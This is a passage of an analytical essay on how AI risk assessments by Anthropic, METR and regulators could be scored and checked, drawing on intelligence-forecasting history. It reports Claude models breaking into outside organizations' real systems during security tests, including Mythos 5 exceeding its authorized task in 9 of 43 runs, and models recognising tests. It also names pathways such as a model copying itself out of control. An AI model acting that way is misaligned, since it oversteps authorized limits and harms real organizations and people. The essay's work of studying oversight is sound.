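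At the companies, the people who approve the assessment also run the business. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject. Anthropic decides what to publish in its own reports, and its control over what METR publishes about Anthropic has varied.

| Published in 2026 | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September: METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
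| October: review of the misalignment rating | Veto the review or redact it | No redactions, but METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology after feedback |
| November: assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November METR had much more access than before, including to unpublished internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could publish little of that data, so readers had to rely more on METR's judgment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep some research secret, but outsiders can't check whether the company applied it fairly.

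METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The American government's 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons had nothing comparable, and its readers learned only later that officials had removed important doubts.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The most informative outside review of an AI risk rating is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to keep the models' aims in line with human wishes.

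Jurkovic and colleagues were much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the report, so their own conclusion is also tentative.

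Their doubt about the methods matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods produce a "low" rating 95 percent of the time when the risk is low. The table shows how a "low" rating should change that 20 percent.

| Chance that the methods miss a high risk | Chance that the risk is high after a "low" rating |
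|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 60% | 14% |

A rating based on the weaker methods should not reassure anyone much. CIA analysts made a similar mistake about Iran in 1978, when they held a belief about the Shah that only a revolution could disprove.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own later tests indicated that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

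METR thinks the risk is low mainly because of what the models can't do, and that reason is weakening. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Once capabilities no longer limit the danger, a "low" rating will depend on the safeguards and training that METR trusts less.

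### Scenarios and past editions

Unlike British pandemic planning, none of the three assessments depends on a single scenario. The International AI Safety Report covers futures to 2030 that range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid acceleration. In February, Anthropic listed eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including hidden flaws in software, corrupted training data for later models and a model that copies itself out of the company's control.

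The incidents of 2026 did not closely match any of Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake. These incidents were not catastrophes, so this is at most a partial miss. But it resembles Britain's error with Covid-19, because the company had anticipated the general kind of danger better than the form it took.

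Nobody appears to have published a score of any earlier edition's accuracy. Anthropic said in February that its later reports would review important decisions and progress on safeguards. Those reviews would show whether the company did its planned work, but not whether its ratings were right.

The August edition corrected part of the earlier account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off in the contractor chats for eleven months. Anthropic had introduced such filters in May 2025, so the eleven months almost certainly included February 2026, when it listed them among its protections. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this in its own report. But a correction appears only when the company finds a problem and decides to publish it, whereas regular scoring would cover every rating.

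### Numbers for events without a base rate

The Canadian intelligence forecasts suggest that assessors should give probabilities with deadlines. But the analysts were forecasting ordinary political events, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Critics can reasonably say that a figure such as 0.4 percent would imply knowledge that nobody has.

Researchers haven't settled on a method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that European rules call for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little or no history.

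A probability range avoids false precision, but confirming it would take a long time. If ten companies each had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, we would expect between 0.1 and 1 catastrophe in a decade. The numbers would still help readers understand what "very low" means. Even a risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to almost 10 percent over twenty years.

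Companies could make checkable forecasts about less serious events that might come before a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic could have stated in February the chance that one of its models would break into an outside organization's systems by August. Such forecasts take little staff time, but if a company published a 10 percent chance and then had an accident, the figure might be quoted in a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving the forecasts confidentially and publishing them after the deadline.

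A company that forecasts small incidents accurately may still be wrong about large ones, since the causes may differ. But readers have good reason to doubt a company's other ratings if its forecasts of small incidents are badly wrong.

### Incident reports as outcomes

A forecast can't be scored until someone finds out what happened, and with AI this can be hard. Anthropic found three break-ins in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which it began in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

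The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. When Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in that report, it didn't know that this version had broken into a real system the month before. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the model relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict that observation, but it shows that serious incidents can go unnoticed for months.

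New state laws will provide more regular data on outcomes. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law, SB 53, also requires the state's emergency office to publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

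Companies could forecast how many incidents they will have to report in the next year, and outsiders could forecast the industry total. The state's summary would show whether the outsiders were right. But the summary gives only an anonymous total, so to check the companies' forecasts, the state would need to name the companies or score their forecasts itself.

California's definition is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The four Claude break-ins probably fit neither description, so a company could have several such cases and report none. If the rule also covered unauthorized access and other near misses, states would have enough cases within a few years to score forecasts. This would also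 mean more paperwork and some trivial reports.

Scoring could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches none, and may look less safe. Regulators should therefore ask how each company searched, and should treat an unreported incident that someone else discovers as much worse than one the company reported.

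### Tests that trigger an update

Governments' AI assessments fell behind in 2026 partly because nothing required officials to revise them when models began breaking into test networks. A rule could require the assessor to review the relevant rating within 30 days after a model first passes a named test. Such a rule would have prompted a review in April.

Good tests are expensive to build and soon become too easy. For its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. A company may also train its models on problems that resemble the test, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. These are good reasons not to treat a model's failure at a dangerous task as proof of safety. They matter less when a test is used as a trigger, because success at the task shows that the model can do it. Frequent reviews might tire readers as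 repeated military alerts do, but a review can end with an unchanged rating and a short explanation.

### Likelihood, priority and scenarios

The Royal Academy of Engineering advised British officials not to set priorities mainly by likelihood. AI assessors would find this advice easier to follow if they reported likelihood separately from severity. In August, Anthropic made several claims that "expected harm" was low, a measure that combines the two. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 1,000 deaths have the same expected toll, but they require different preparations.

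Reporting the two separately would require only one more column in a table, but it would not settle how much to spend on an extreme danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate well. A group that wants attention could assign the highest priority to any imaginable disaster, so assessors would have to explain why each one is plausible.

They would also need to limit the number of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a catalog of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with many overlapping entries, and no company could plan for each of them. The most useful scenarios are those that require different responses, as the two sets of break-ins in 2026 did. Engineers could have prevented the four Claude cases by checking that the test had no internet connection. That check would not have helped in the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, where staff had connected the model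 deliberately and it went beyond its assigned task.

### Outside reviewers and what they leave out

The May review shows the value of outside reviewers, since METR found two faults that Anthropic's own process had missed, a miscounted survey answer and a weak argument. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. An Illinois law will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

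Reviewers also need to list what they had to leave out, as METR did in November. Describing each omission in general terms and explaining the reason for it would let readers judge how much of the argument they are taking on trust. Companies would have to spend time negotiating these lists, and some descriptions could reveal secrets, a problem METR encountered with some of Anthropic's redactions.

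A more serious concern is that few organizations have the skills to do this work. METR alone assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If its methods have a blind spot, its reviews of all four companies may share it. METR also needs the companies' permission to see private evidence, so it may hesitate to offend them even if it takes no money from them. Legally required audits would reduce that dependence. Until then, companies could use several reviewers with different methods, as Anthropic has begun to do with SecureBio and Accenture.

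### Where the comparison breaks down

The most helpful difference between AI and the usual subjects of threat assessments is that researchers can test an AI system many times, while an intelligence agency can observe an event such as a Russian decision to invade only once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had authorized in 9 of 43 runs of one security challenge, affecting real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 10 to 36 percent.

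But the result applies only to similar conditions. In Anthropic's first search, 3 of about 141,000 transcripts contained a break-in, a rate almost 10,000 times lower. Anthropic chose those transcripts because the model could have reached the internet, though it may not have done so in most of them. The tasks also differed, so neither rate shows how often models will misbehave in ordinary use.

Another difference is that a company may be assessing a product it wants to sell. The CIA answers to politicians, but it doesn't profit from the threats it assesses. In February Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its own continued AI development outweighed the harms to society, a question on which no company is neutral. Companies don't always choose the most reassuring rating. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, and OpenAI gave two models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", although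 that rating may also impress customers who want a capable model. Companies do have better access to the evidence than intelligence analysts, because a developer can inspect its own model, while a foreign government hides its plans.

AI also changes faster than most threats on official lists. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the 15 July cutoff for Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The review was still useful as a check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it could not show how dangerous the newest model was. By the time anyone has scored ten years of forecasts, the early ones will be about systems that nobody uses. The scores may therefore be better evidence of whether an assessor tends to overestimate or underestimate risk than of the current level of risk.

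Finally, the worst outcomes have no precedent, but this need not prevent an estimate. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated the chance of a severe nuclear accident before any commercial reactor had melted down, by combining the recorded failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this is harder with AI because engineers can't divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways its developers never considered. An estimate of catastrophic loss of control therefore depends on judgment at almost every step, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts disagree about both the possible scenarios and the numbers to put into them.
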